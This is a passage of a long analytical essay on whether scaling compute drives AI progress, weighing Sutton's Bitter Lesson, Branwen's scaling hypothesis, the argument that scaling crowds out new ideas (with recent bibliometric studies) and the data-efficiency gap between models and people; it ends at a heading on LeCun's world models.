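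This weakens Sutton's first premise. Over a three-year project, falling prices give a researcher on a fixed budget about three times as much compute, which is useful but far from the "massively more computation" that Sutton expects. A laboratory that keeps up with the frontier gets 125 times as much because its investors keep paying more. Nielsen expected rising budgets to help, and he guessed that compute per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over a few decades. At the current rate, a million-fold improvement would take almost 39 years.

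The source of the growth matters because disappointing AI results would affect prices and budgets differently. Computing became cheaper for decades while AI was mostly a disappointment, but budgets on today's scale depend on investors believing that the next model will be worth the money. Branwen described OpenAI's plan in 2020 as a cycle in which new capabilities would bring in funding for more compute, which would bring new capabilities. If returns fell, that cycle could run in reverse and reduce the supply of compute that Sutton takes for granted.

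### Gwern Branwen's stronger claim

Branwen goes further than Sutton by making a claim about scaling in the strict sense. Sutton holds that general methods beat specialised ones, which leaves room for a long series of new general methods. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers would need to find only one architecture that scales well. They could then train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour would emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its data.

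GPT-3 was the evidence that persuaded Branwen. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, but much the same simple design. It could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had built it to do so. Branwen had expected that scaling might be hard to justify beyond about 100 billion parameters.

To explain how such abilities could emerge, Branwen follows a model as it learns to predict text one character at a time. With no knowledge, it needs 8 bits of information per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5 bits, spelling brings it to 3 or 4, and associations between words bring it below 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense, and each further reduction takes more training. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" would save less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7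 bits, and Branwen thinks models need common sense, logic and an understanding of other minds to close the gap.

If he is right, the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable ones.

Branwen also gives reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or models far too large to build, and the argument had always struck him as too much like a magic trick. He calculated that 1,000 times more compute than GPT-3 would reduce the loss by roughly another 30%, but he didn't know what abilities this would bring, and he knew of nobody who did. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) turn this uncertainty into an objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Although experiments can refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, they can't refute the claim that new abilities will emerge unless someone predicts which ones and when.

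Branwen's 2020 bet on scaling has held up better than most forecasts from that year. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that it had held up. Larger models have kept gaining abilities since then, but developers also changed their data and training methods, so these gains don't isolate the effect of scale. Ilya Sutskever, whom Branwen named in 2020 as a leading believer in scaling, now says that the age of scaling lasted until about 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

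Branwen's claim that the architecture hardly mattered is more doubtful. He thought that even recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would probably have worked, and that Transformers were mostly more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that Transformers were about 350 times as efficient for a typical notable model of 2023. With compute growing fivefold a year, a laboratory that stayed with LSTMs would have needed less than four extra years to catch up, but about 16 if it had relied on falling prices alone. The length of the delay therefore depends on how fast budgets grow.

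Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), responds to people who credit inventions by arguing that compute has to come first. He says researchers find most ideas through trial and error, which takes compute, and then publish a tidier story about deep insight. His example is residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output and so make very deep networks easier to train. By his account, someone published the idea in 1988, but it worked only at a scale too small to be useful, and the field forgot it until 2015, when it transformed deep learning. This is good evidence that an idea can be useless without enough compute, but researchers still had to think of it again.

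The same interview includes a case in which scaling fell short. After OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2, large reinforcement learning projects fizzled out on hard problems outside simulated games. Branwen began to think he had been too optimistic about AI. He changed his mind when GPT models offered another approach, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data and then needs only a little reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was a general method with plenty of compute, but it had stalled until researchers could combine it with another method.

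### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton isn't convinced that large language models are a good example of *The Bitter Lesson*, though many people cite it as a reason to build larger ones. He told Patel that the models clearly use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, the strategy that lost in chess and Go. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which he says would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

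Sutton uses "experience" to mean acting, seeing what happens and receiving rewards. A language model in pretraining learns what a person wrote in a given situation, but it gets no feedback on whether that was the right thing to do. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn on the job as an employee does.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed say in the Sequoia Capital episode that synthetic data doesn't solve the problem. Javed asks who would generate it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. People have to decide which synthetic data is good, so the method can grow only as fast as human expertise allows. Sutton and Javed have a stake in this argument because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from experience.

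In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that learning from people and learning from experience work well together. Reinforcement learning has produced models that perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it couldn't have done so without starting from a pretrained model. Patel also points to AlphaGo, which learned from human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero later surpassed it without them. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, since the supply is limited but may get the field to whatever comes next.

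Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts that animals learn in the way Sutton describes. As Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy thinks evolution provides much of an animal's ability before it is born. Pretraining might play a similar part for a machine. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Mowshowitz accepts that an architecture built around continual learning could be better, but he considers it confused to claim, as Sutton does, that language models have no goals and no intelligence.

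The progress of reasoning models supports Patel's side for now, because they improved greatly by learning from their own attempts after pretraining on human text. Sutton agrees that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but he objects that people who start there have always become locked into that approach, though he admits he is speculating about why. Patel, in turn, accepts that present models can't keep learning on the job, need far too many examples and depend on data that will run out. He also notes that people still design the tasks used in reinforcement learning, so Javed's question about the engineers on vacation applies to reasoning models too.

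### What the argument implies about a slowdown

If compute has been the main driver of progress, falling returns to compute simply slow it down. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year. Suppose that compute supplies half of that rise and that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. If each doubling then added half as many, the score would rise by 10.5 points a year. Other sources of progress would have to contribute 50% more to restore the old rate, and neither Sutton nor Branwen gives any reason to expect that to happen by itself.

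Progress would slow even more if developers stopped increasing their spending and relied on falling prices. Compute would then contribute only about 1.6 points a year instead of 7. The total would be about 8.6 points, and probably less, because scale-dependent innovations would also grow in value more slowly.

Sutton's history contains a more hopeful pattern, in which one approach levels off and another then brings a breakthrough. These breakthroughs came because compute kept growing until search and learning became practical, not because the earlier approaches had levelled off. Many researchers who had built in human knowledge resisted the change. If language models levelled off, progress would recover in the same way only if compute continued to grow and somebody was working on a method that could use it.

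In that case, Sutton would advise looking for new methods that keep improving with more compute, starting with learning from experience. Researchers could test such a method by giving it more compute without adding human data, tasks or corrections. If it kept improving, a lack of new human input would not be limiting it.

The advice changes if compute stops growing. Sutton writes that with constant computation, human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". Deep Blue's designers faced a constraint like this in 1997. They couldn't wait 20 years for the compute behind AlphaZero, so their 8,000 features were a sensible choice. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget would have similar reasons to build in symmetries, expert rules and other knowledge that a model might have learned from a larger training run.

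## The argument that scaling displaces new ideas

One of Sutton's premises was that time spent on one approach is time not spent on another. Critics of scaling now apply the same reasoning to large language models. Their full argument has four premises:

1. Scaling takes money, researchers and compute that other approaches would otherwise have had.
2. As a result, researchers find new concepts more slowly.
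3. AI can't get much further without such concepts.
4. If returns from scaling fell, the money, people and compute would move to the search for new concepts and be productive there.

If all four premises are true, diminishing returns would slow progress at first and speed it up later. The first two are about what scaling has already done, so the past decade offers some evidence on them. Either could be true without the other. Scaling could have taken people away from other approaches without slowing discovery, if those approaches had little to offer. Discovery could also have slowed for reasons unrelated to scaling, perhaps because researchers had already found the easiest ideas.

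### Chollet's charge against OpenAI

François Chollet made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, when he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by 5 to 10 years. His reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement over its language models had drawn nearly everyone into working on the same thing. As he remembered it, far fewer people worked on AI around 2015, but they explored more directions.

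The figure of 5 to 10 years is hard to derive from these two mechanisms. GPT-3 had come out about four years before the June 2024 interview, and ChatGPT less than two. Even if all work on other approaches had stopped the day OpenAI released GPT-3, the field would have lost only about four years of that work by the time of the interview. To get a larger loss, one has to assume either that the harm would continue for years, perhaps because a generation of students had learned only one approach, or that the new money would have gone to other approaches if language models had not attracted it, making those four years unusually productive.

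Laboratories have become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training compute. Other researchers then have to rediscover what one company already knows, and they may spend months on ideas it has tried and rejected.

The delay this causes varies from case to case. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, R1, so the secret lasted about four months. This was probably an easy case, because OpenAI had shown that the method worked. If a laboratory never releases a product based on a promising idea it has found, outsiders may not know there is anything to look for.

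Scaling is only partly to blame for the secrecy. It made research so expensive that laboratories came to depend on investors and paying customers, which gave them a reason to keep their methods secret. But a company would have at least as much reason to hide a profitable method that needed little compute, since any rival could copy it cheaply.

### Hooker on who can take part

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, similarly argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the belief in scaling has pushed universities to the margins, concentrated breakthroughs in wealthy regions and led industry laboratories to stop publishing. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her as saying that the rising need for compute "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress".

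In *The changing space of optimization*, her lecture slides for a 2025 summer school, she writes that scaling carries less risk than inventing new ways to train models and fits companies' quarterly planning. A manager with a scaling law can estimate what the next training run will achieve before paying for it, but nobody can make a similar forecast for an untested idea. If both projects have the same expected benefit, the manager has good reason to choose the predictable one, even though the field might learn more from the other.

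This explains how scaling could displace new ideas inside a company with plenty of money, and why the displacement would hurt new concepts more than better recipes.

Hooker also gives examples that suggest universities are less excluded than they seem. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. If small models can do this well, a research group doesn't need the largest budget to build something useful. However, Meta made Llama-3 and Cohere made Aya 23, so these examples don't show that a university could have built such models.

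She also credits much of recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, and retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up documents before answering. Researchers developed these techniques or made them work well while companies were scaling as fast as they could. This is evidence against the broadest form of the second premise, that scaling has slowed the discovery of ideas in general. A narrower form could still be true, because nearly all of these techniques improve language models. Researchers may have found many ideas that help the leading approach while neglecting any that would replace it.

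### How a winning method keeps its lead

Five years before her essay on scaling, Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argued that this can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. The danger grows as chips become more specialised, because it costs more to work on ideas the chips were not designed for.

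Suppose that two methods today need the same number of calculations to reach a given result, but one runs at 40% of a chip's peak speed and the other at 4%, because the chip is poorly suited to it. The second method then takes ten times as long and costs about ten times as much. A researcher with a small budget might give it up even though it needs no more calculations than the first, and a company would have no reason to develop it.

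*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an idea that might be held back in this way. A text diffusion model starts with noise and refines a whole passage over several steps, whereas an ordinary language model produces one token after another. Diffusion might prove better in the long run, but chip designers have concentrated on Transformers that produce one token at a time. The same paper notes that the lottery can also speed up progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, did well partly because graphics chips suited it, and researchers who then concentrated on similar networks made rapid progress.

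Researchers have some influence over which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would also help create a market for it. That seems realistic for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but a university group with an unproven idea has much less influence over what manufacturers build.

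A method can also stay ahead because more people work on it. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), once a class of models gains recognition, researchers do more follow-up work on it, adapt it to more situations and tune it more, which improves its results. The better results then seem to confirm that it was the right choice. This may explain some of the Transformer's measured lead over the LSTM.

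Through these mechanisms, the first premise could lead to the second without anyone noticing. If scaling takes the people who would have improved a rival method, that method will perform badly in comparisons, which discourages others from working on it. This does not establish that a better method has been lost, because a bad idea would also produce poor results and attract little interest.

### Measuring the narrowing of computer science

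*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure displacement. The team analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and 73,089 peer reviews, and followed the topics of 3.7 million researchers. Their theory is that breakthroughs come from recombining existing ideas, so a field that converges on its most successful method may lose the variety of ideas needed for the next breakthrough.

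They first measured how evenly researchers spread their attention. For each paper, they picked out the ten most distinctive words in the abstract. They then counted how many papers shared each word in a given year and calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. With the counts sorted from smallest (x₁) to largest (xₙ), the formula is:

G = 2 × Σ(i × xᵢ) / (n × Σxᵢ) − (n + 1) / n

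A coefficient of zero means every word gets equal attention, and values near one mean a few words get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat from 1990 until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Citation inequality also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

We can get a sense of the size of this change by imagining a field with only four topics.

| Smallest topic | Second | Third | Largest topic | Gini coefficient |
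|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 30% | 41% | 0.26 |
| 7% | 17% | 29% | 47% | 0.33 |

In this invented field, the most popular topic gains six percentage points and the least popular loses three. The shift is clear, but the field is still far from having everyone work on the same topic.

Growth in the number of papers could also have raised the coefficient, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the coefficient didn't change during the decades of growth before 2017. In a small sample, many words appear only once, which makes the counts look equal. In a larger sample, common words repeat more often and the counts become less equal.

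The timing weakens the case that scaling caused the rise, which begins in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. Developers have relied heavily on scaling only since about 2020. Lu and colleagues plot three-year averages, which could blur the start of a change by about a year, but not by three. The figures are consistent with a very good new method attracting attention before companies spent billions on enlarging it. Scaling may have kept the trend going, but the study can't separate its effect from the method's.

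### Researchers who moved into AI

The same study labels each researcher as AI, systems or theory for every year they published, based on the field of most of their papers that year. It counts a change of label from one active year to the next as a move. Researchers made 918,862 moves between 1990 and 2025, 53.81% of them into AI. Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

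AI's net gain from other fields was smaller than the 53.81% figure suggests, because the figure counts moves into AI without subtracting moves out. Someone who alternates between AI and databases adds moves in both directions, so a field with no net gain could still be the destination of close to half of all moves. About 494,000 moves ended in AI and 424,000 ended elsewhere. If all 424,000 were moves out of AI, its net gain over 36 years was about 70,000. The true gain is larger because some people moved between other fields, such as systems and theory, but the published total doesn't show how much larger.

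In every year of the study, more people also moved into AI than out of it. This was happening long before large language models, so the total can't show how many extra people scaling attracted.

A bigger problem is how broadly the study defines AI. The label covers evolutionary algorithms, fuzzy logic, logical reasoning, planning and even applications of QR codes. If a researcher abandoned a logic-based rival to language models to work on language models, the study would not detect a move, because both topics have the same label. The first premise depends above all on moves of this kind. The study would also count a researcher who left database work to build such a rival as moving into AI.

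Lu and colleagues describe the researchers who move into AI as mid-career and of moderate standing. But they measure age from a researcher's first publication, and in their model the probability of moving peaks 31.8 years after it, when most researchers would be in their fifties. If so, other parts of computer science are losing some of their most experienced specialists, who would be hard to replace.

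The peer reviews might show another way in which convergence harms unusual work. Reviewers' stated confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 5. The study suggests that large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers, and that many now have to judge AI methods outside their expertise. An unfamiliar idea could easily suffer when its reviewers are unsure. However, the conferences in the sample changed a great deal over the period. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is the only series included before 2021, and most of the others appear only from 2023 or 2024. The researchers adjusted each conference's scores to a common scale, but that may not remove all the differences between them.

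### The rise and fall of "ideas"

To test whether fewer new ideas are appearing, Lu and colleagues treat every noun in a paper's title or abstract as an idea. A noun is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. They count an idea as born when its noun first becomes stable and dead when the noun has not been stable for three years in a row, though it can return.

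By this measure, the share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, and fell after each jump. AI gained more from each wave than other fields did. After the second wave, the rate of new ideas in the other fields dropped below its pre-2012 level. The stock of living ideas rose to a higher level after each breakthrough, then fell below the ceiling the researchers had fitted to it. The shortfall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. Another shortfall has begun since language models took off in 2022, although the researchers say they need more years of data to be sure.

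New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. Computer scientists used the word "attention" long before 2017, so a count of new nouns would miss the main idea behind the Transformer. A word can also disappear because the idea it named has succeeded. If everyone stopped writing "connectionism", an old name for the study of neural networks, the idea would be counted as dead just when neural networks had taken over the field. The researchers got the same results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns. This partly addresses the first problem, since "self-attention" could then count as new, but it doesn't address the second.

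The shortfalls also depend on how the researchers drew the ceilings. They fitted the number of living ideas in each period with this curve:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The number starts at n₀, grows at a rate set by r, and levels off at n₀ + K. After a chosen year t_d, the formula multiplies the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), which makes it decline at rate r_d. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly values. Such a flexible curve can fit nearly any smooth rise and fall, so its ceiling is weak evidence of how many ideas the field could have supported.

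The most recent years are even less certain. A noun also has to appear in ten papers the following year, and the data come from December 2025, so it was too early to know which of 2025's nouns would last.

Even if the pattern is accurate, it isn't specific to scaling. The same study finds a similar cycle in structural biology after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which uses frozen samples to reveal the shapes of proteins. New ideas there had begun to decline before the method received its main recognition in 2015. Perhaps any breakthrough gives researchers many new things to try, and they run out of the easy ones after a few years. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, produced fairly few new ideas but revived many old ones, because researchers could return to problems they had been unable to solve. The displacement argument would not lead us to expect that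 effect.

The history of AI doesn't clearly support the second premise either. Lu and colleagues count three breakthroughs: AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models. Attention was equally spread before each of the first two, so we can't tell from them whether more variety would have brought them sooner. The third arrived after attention had been narrowing for about five years. A defender of the theory could reply that language models mostly exploited the Transformer, and that the real test will be whether anyone finds its successor. That is reasonable, but it means the central claim, that convergence delays the next breakthrough, hasn't been tested yet.

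Outsiders can't see the most relevant research, which is what major laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tried and chose not to publish. Published papers overstate how much the field has narrowed if those laboratories are quietly exploring many alternatives, and understate it if nearly all their staff work on the next language model.

### A narrowing that began before ChatGPT

A month later, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found a similar trend, but dated its start earlier. The researchers examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, including about 440,000 computer-science papers posted between 2015 and 2025 on arXiv, a free archive of research papers. They measured topic diversity as the average difference in vocabulary between randomly chosen pairs of papers, on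 a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap).

The diversity of computer science fell at an almost constant rate from 2015, while that of mathematics and physics barely changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and if anything it had slowed slightly since 2021.

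| Papers compared by | Yearly change, 2015–2022 | Yearly change, 2022–2025 | Total change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific terms | −0.0019 | −0.0011 | −0.016 |
| All words | −0.0033 | −0.0025 | −0.030 |

These totals are small because two random papers hardly overlap, so the average is always close to 1. It is hard to say what a fall of 0.016 means for the variety of research. The contrast with mathematics and physics is more informative because it suggests that something particular to computer science caused the narrowing. The slowdown is less certain, since it is barely statistically significant when the researchers compare scientific terms and could be due to chance when they compare all words.

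The two studies disagree about the years before 2017, with one finding that attention was flat and the other that diversity was already falling. They cover different collections of papers, and part of the fall in diversity on arXiv might come from changes in who posts there. But both find that the narrowing began well before 2020. If scaling were the main cause, we would expect the narrowing to have sped up as companies multiplied their spending, but on arXiv it did not.

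In defence of the displacement argument, convergence slows once most researchers have converged, because fewer are left to join. The narrowing could therefore have slowed even if scaling still attracted researchers as strongly as before. Both studies also examine published papers, whereas the effect of scaling may be strongest inside companies. Still, the success of deep learning explains the narrowing in published research better than the growth of budgets after GPT-3 does.

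### Whether other approaches have shrunk

The amount of research in an area can increase even as its share of a growing field falls. According to Lu and colleagues, work outside AI fell from 60% of computer-science papers to under 45% between 2017 and 2025. If the total number of papers grew by more than a third, the number outside AI still rose.

It almost certainly did. The regional trends that Bekkerman and colleagues report add up to an increase in the yearly number of computer-science papers on arXiv of about 4,300 each year until 2022 and about 13,100 each year afterward. At those rates, researchers posted about 60,000 more papers in 2025 than in 2017. The yearly average over that period was about 40,000, so output must have grown at least 2.5-fold. If all of computer science had grown that fast, work outside AI would have nearly doubled despite its smaller share.

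These counts probably exaggerate the growth in research. Some of the increase comes from computer scientists who used to publish elsewhere, and Bekkerman and colleagues link part of the recent acceleration to the use of language models in writing papers. The counts also don't directly measure work on rivals to language models. Research on networks or databases would count as growth outside AI, though it is unlikely to produce a new theory of learning. Testing the first premise properly would require counting the people and money behind particular rivals each year, which neither study does.

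The success of scaling may also have attracted money that AI would not otherwise have received. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI research once had $1 billion a year and spent 30% of it, or $300 million, on approaches other than the leading one. If scaling's success then raised the total to $20 billion and cut the share for other approaches to 3%, they would receive $600 million, twice as much as before.

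But more money doesn't always buy more research. If competition for staff tripled researchers' pay over the same period, $600 million would hire only as many people as $200 million did before. The other approaches would have lost a third of their researchers even though their funding had doubled. A company that pays very high salaries can therefore displace research elsewhere without reducing the funding for that research.

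This makes the first premise more convincing for experienced researchers than for money. Investors can add billions of dollars in a year, and some have backed companies founded by people, such as Sutskever and LeCun, who doubt that language models are enough. Those investors might never have considered AI without the success of ChatGPT. But experienced researchers take many years to train, so a laboratory that hires one usually takes that person away from other work. Compute is in between, because manufacturers can make more chips but need time to expand production.

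### When concentration is efficient

Even if scaling has drawn researchers away from other approaches, this would slow discovery only if they would have discovered more there. Scientists often make faster progress when many work on the same method, because they share tools, check each other's results and build on the same knowledge. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they argue that a field can pursue its leading method and still keep enough variety for a successor to emerge. They worry that computer science is not keeping enough variety.

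A simple model shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a field has a leading approach A and a neglected approach B, and that the number of discoveries from each grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so each additional researcher adds less than the one before. The table gives the expected discoveries, in arbitrary units, when A and B are equally promising and when a group of any given size would discover three times as much working on A as on B.

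| Researchers on A and B | All discoveries, equally promising | All discoveries, A three times as promising | Discoveries from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 7.1 |
| 90 and 10 | 12.6 | 31.6 | 3.2 |
| 180 and 20 | 17.9 | 44.7 | 4.5 |

If the two approaches are equally promising, moving from an even split to a 90–10 split reduces the number of discoveries by about a tenth. If approach A is three times as promising as the other, the 90–10 split is the best one possible. In both cases, doubling the size of the field more than makes up for the narrowing, provided that all discoveries are equally valuable.

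The critics think the field needs something from B, however many improvements it finds in A. In the model, moving to the 90–10 split cuts discoveries from B by more than half. Even after the field doubles in size, those discoveries are still 37% below their original level.

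## Whether further progress needs new concepts

The third premise of the displacement argument is that AI can't get much further without ideas from neglected approaches. Losing those ideas matters most if this is true. People who hold this premise usually mean that bigger versions of today's models will still learn new things far less efficiently than a person does, and that closing the gap will take an idea nobody has yet shown to work. They rarely mean that language models will stop improving.

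### Sutskever's missing principle

Ilya Sutskever set out this view in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. His main observation is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so skill at one task carries over poorly to others. He describes a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that one out, it brings back the first. Yet the same models do very well on difficult programming tests.

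Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores without improving general ability. That would help explain Naam's finding that progress on real research work trails progress on tests.

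Evolution might explain some of the human advantage. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and neither existed until recently. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

The one ingredient Sutskever discusses in detail is a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. Reasoning models usually get a reward only for the final answer. With a good value function, a model that abandoned a line of thought after 1,000 steps could learn immediately not to try it again. But Sutskever says anything a value function makes possible can also be done without one, only more slowly. In the terms used here, that makes it a better recipe rather than a new concept. He has ideas about the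 deeper principle but won't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work.

Sutskever doubts that 100 times the scale would transform AI, though he is sure it would make a difference. He therefore expects researchers to go back to trying many different ideas, as they did before 2020, but with far larger computers. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will pass 100 times the level of November 2025 before the end of 2028. Reaching that scale may not settle whether he is right, because he doesn't define a transformation. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

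In the interview, Sutskever said that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". Three days after it came out, he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The clarified claim is easier to defend but supports the displacement argument less, because if models keep improving without the missing principle, developers may never see the falling returns that are supposed to prompt them to look for it.

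### How much more data models need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates the gap between people and AI models in sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs to become competent at something. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The gap is enormous even at the low end, but Patel's "close to a million fold" is near the top of his own range.

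The gap is smaller for driving. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenage learner, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life as training.

Patel is most struck by how much data models need for each additional skill after pretraining. Companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning can have a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. He concludes that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they learn much more from each example than they did a few years ago.

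As further evidence, he cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training tricks that way. The evidence is suggestive at best, because rivals can also read about tricks or work them out themselves, as DeepSeek did with reasoning training.

AI can be useful despite poor sample efficiency, as Patel himself points out, because a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. If it spent $100 million teaching a model one skill and customers used that skill a billion times, the training would cost 10 cents per use. No employer could spend that much training one accountant. Spreading the cost this way works for common tasks that developers can prepare for in advance, but much less well for jobs that involve something unfamiliar every week.

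### Whether a bigger network would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, and the human brain has far more connections than any language model has parameters. Perhaps models only need to grow. Patel rejects this using the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the floor, the N term is the error from having too few parameters, and the D term is the error from having too few training tokens. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and training tokens, the parameter error is 0.28/0.34, or about 82%, of the data error.

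An infinitely large network would have no parameter error, so its data error could rise to 1.82 times the old level without increasing the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A model that needed 50,000 times as much text as a person would still need nearly 6,000 times as much.

The calculation is correct for that formula, but the formula may not apply. A reply in the discussion of Gwern's essay *Scaling Hypothesis 2* points out that Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best use of compute, not of data, and tested one family of networks with mostly conventional settings. Researchers have since got considerably more out of the same data by repeating it, combining several models and penalising large parameters more heavily. The reply estimates the gain at around tenfold.

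Gwern proposes training enormous networks on very little data, with unusually large adjustments at each step. This might produce a different scaling law in which network size helps much more. Nobody has shown that it works at the scale he has in mind. If it did, it would be hard to classify as either scaling or innovation, because it would combine far more parameters with a new way of training them. Patel's calculation is still good evidence against simply scaling up current methods, which the scaling debate is mostly about.

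### Whether the comparison is fair

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay published shortly before Patel's, argues that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. A teenager starts driving lessons with years of experience of how objects move and what other people are likely to do, while a new network starts with none.

The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the clues that people use without thinking in a simple platform game, such as what a ladder or a monster looks like. When they hid the main clues about objects all at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and their moves became almost random. Hiding what objects were and what they were for had little effect on a reinforcement learning agent, because it had never relied on such knowledge.

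Patel answers two versions of this reply. Evolution can't have stored a pretrained model in our genes, he says, because the genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a frontier model takes up terabytes. It could still have supplied good settings and goals for learning. The huge amount of data from our senses can't be the main explanation either, because blind and deaf people receive much less of it and are just as intelligent. Gwern makes the same point about the senses in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He also doubts that children learn faster because they choose what to explore, since their choices aren't especially informative.

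Self-driving cars may also be a poor example because the extra miles may partly make up for a small computer in the car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at low precision, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion connections. Patel's factor of 8.5 applies to a model with a good balance of size and data. A model that is much too small can need vastly more data than a balanced one, and below a certain size it can't reach the target with any amount of data.

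Pretraining gives models plenty of background knowledge, so it is harder to explain away the amount of data they still need for each new skill. They can learn some things quickly. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. But the model's parameters don't change, so it needs the documentation again in the next session, whereas people keep what they learn and build on it.

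The essay's author expects better methods to help here, especially model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the consequences of its actions and then practises in its own simulation. EfficientZero V2, a system of this type, beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play, but did badly on games where rewards are rare. Such systems need less data because they do more calculation per example. If people also learn from little data this way, better sample efficiency will increase the demand for compute.

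Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. The author, who thinks the gap mostly disappears, agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing. He expected them to resemble current ones, while Byrnes expected a bigger departure. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person.

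### LeCun's world models

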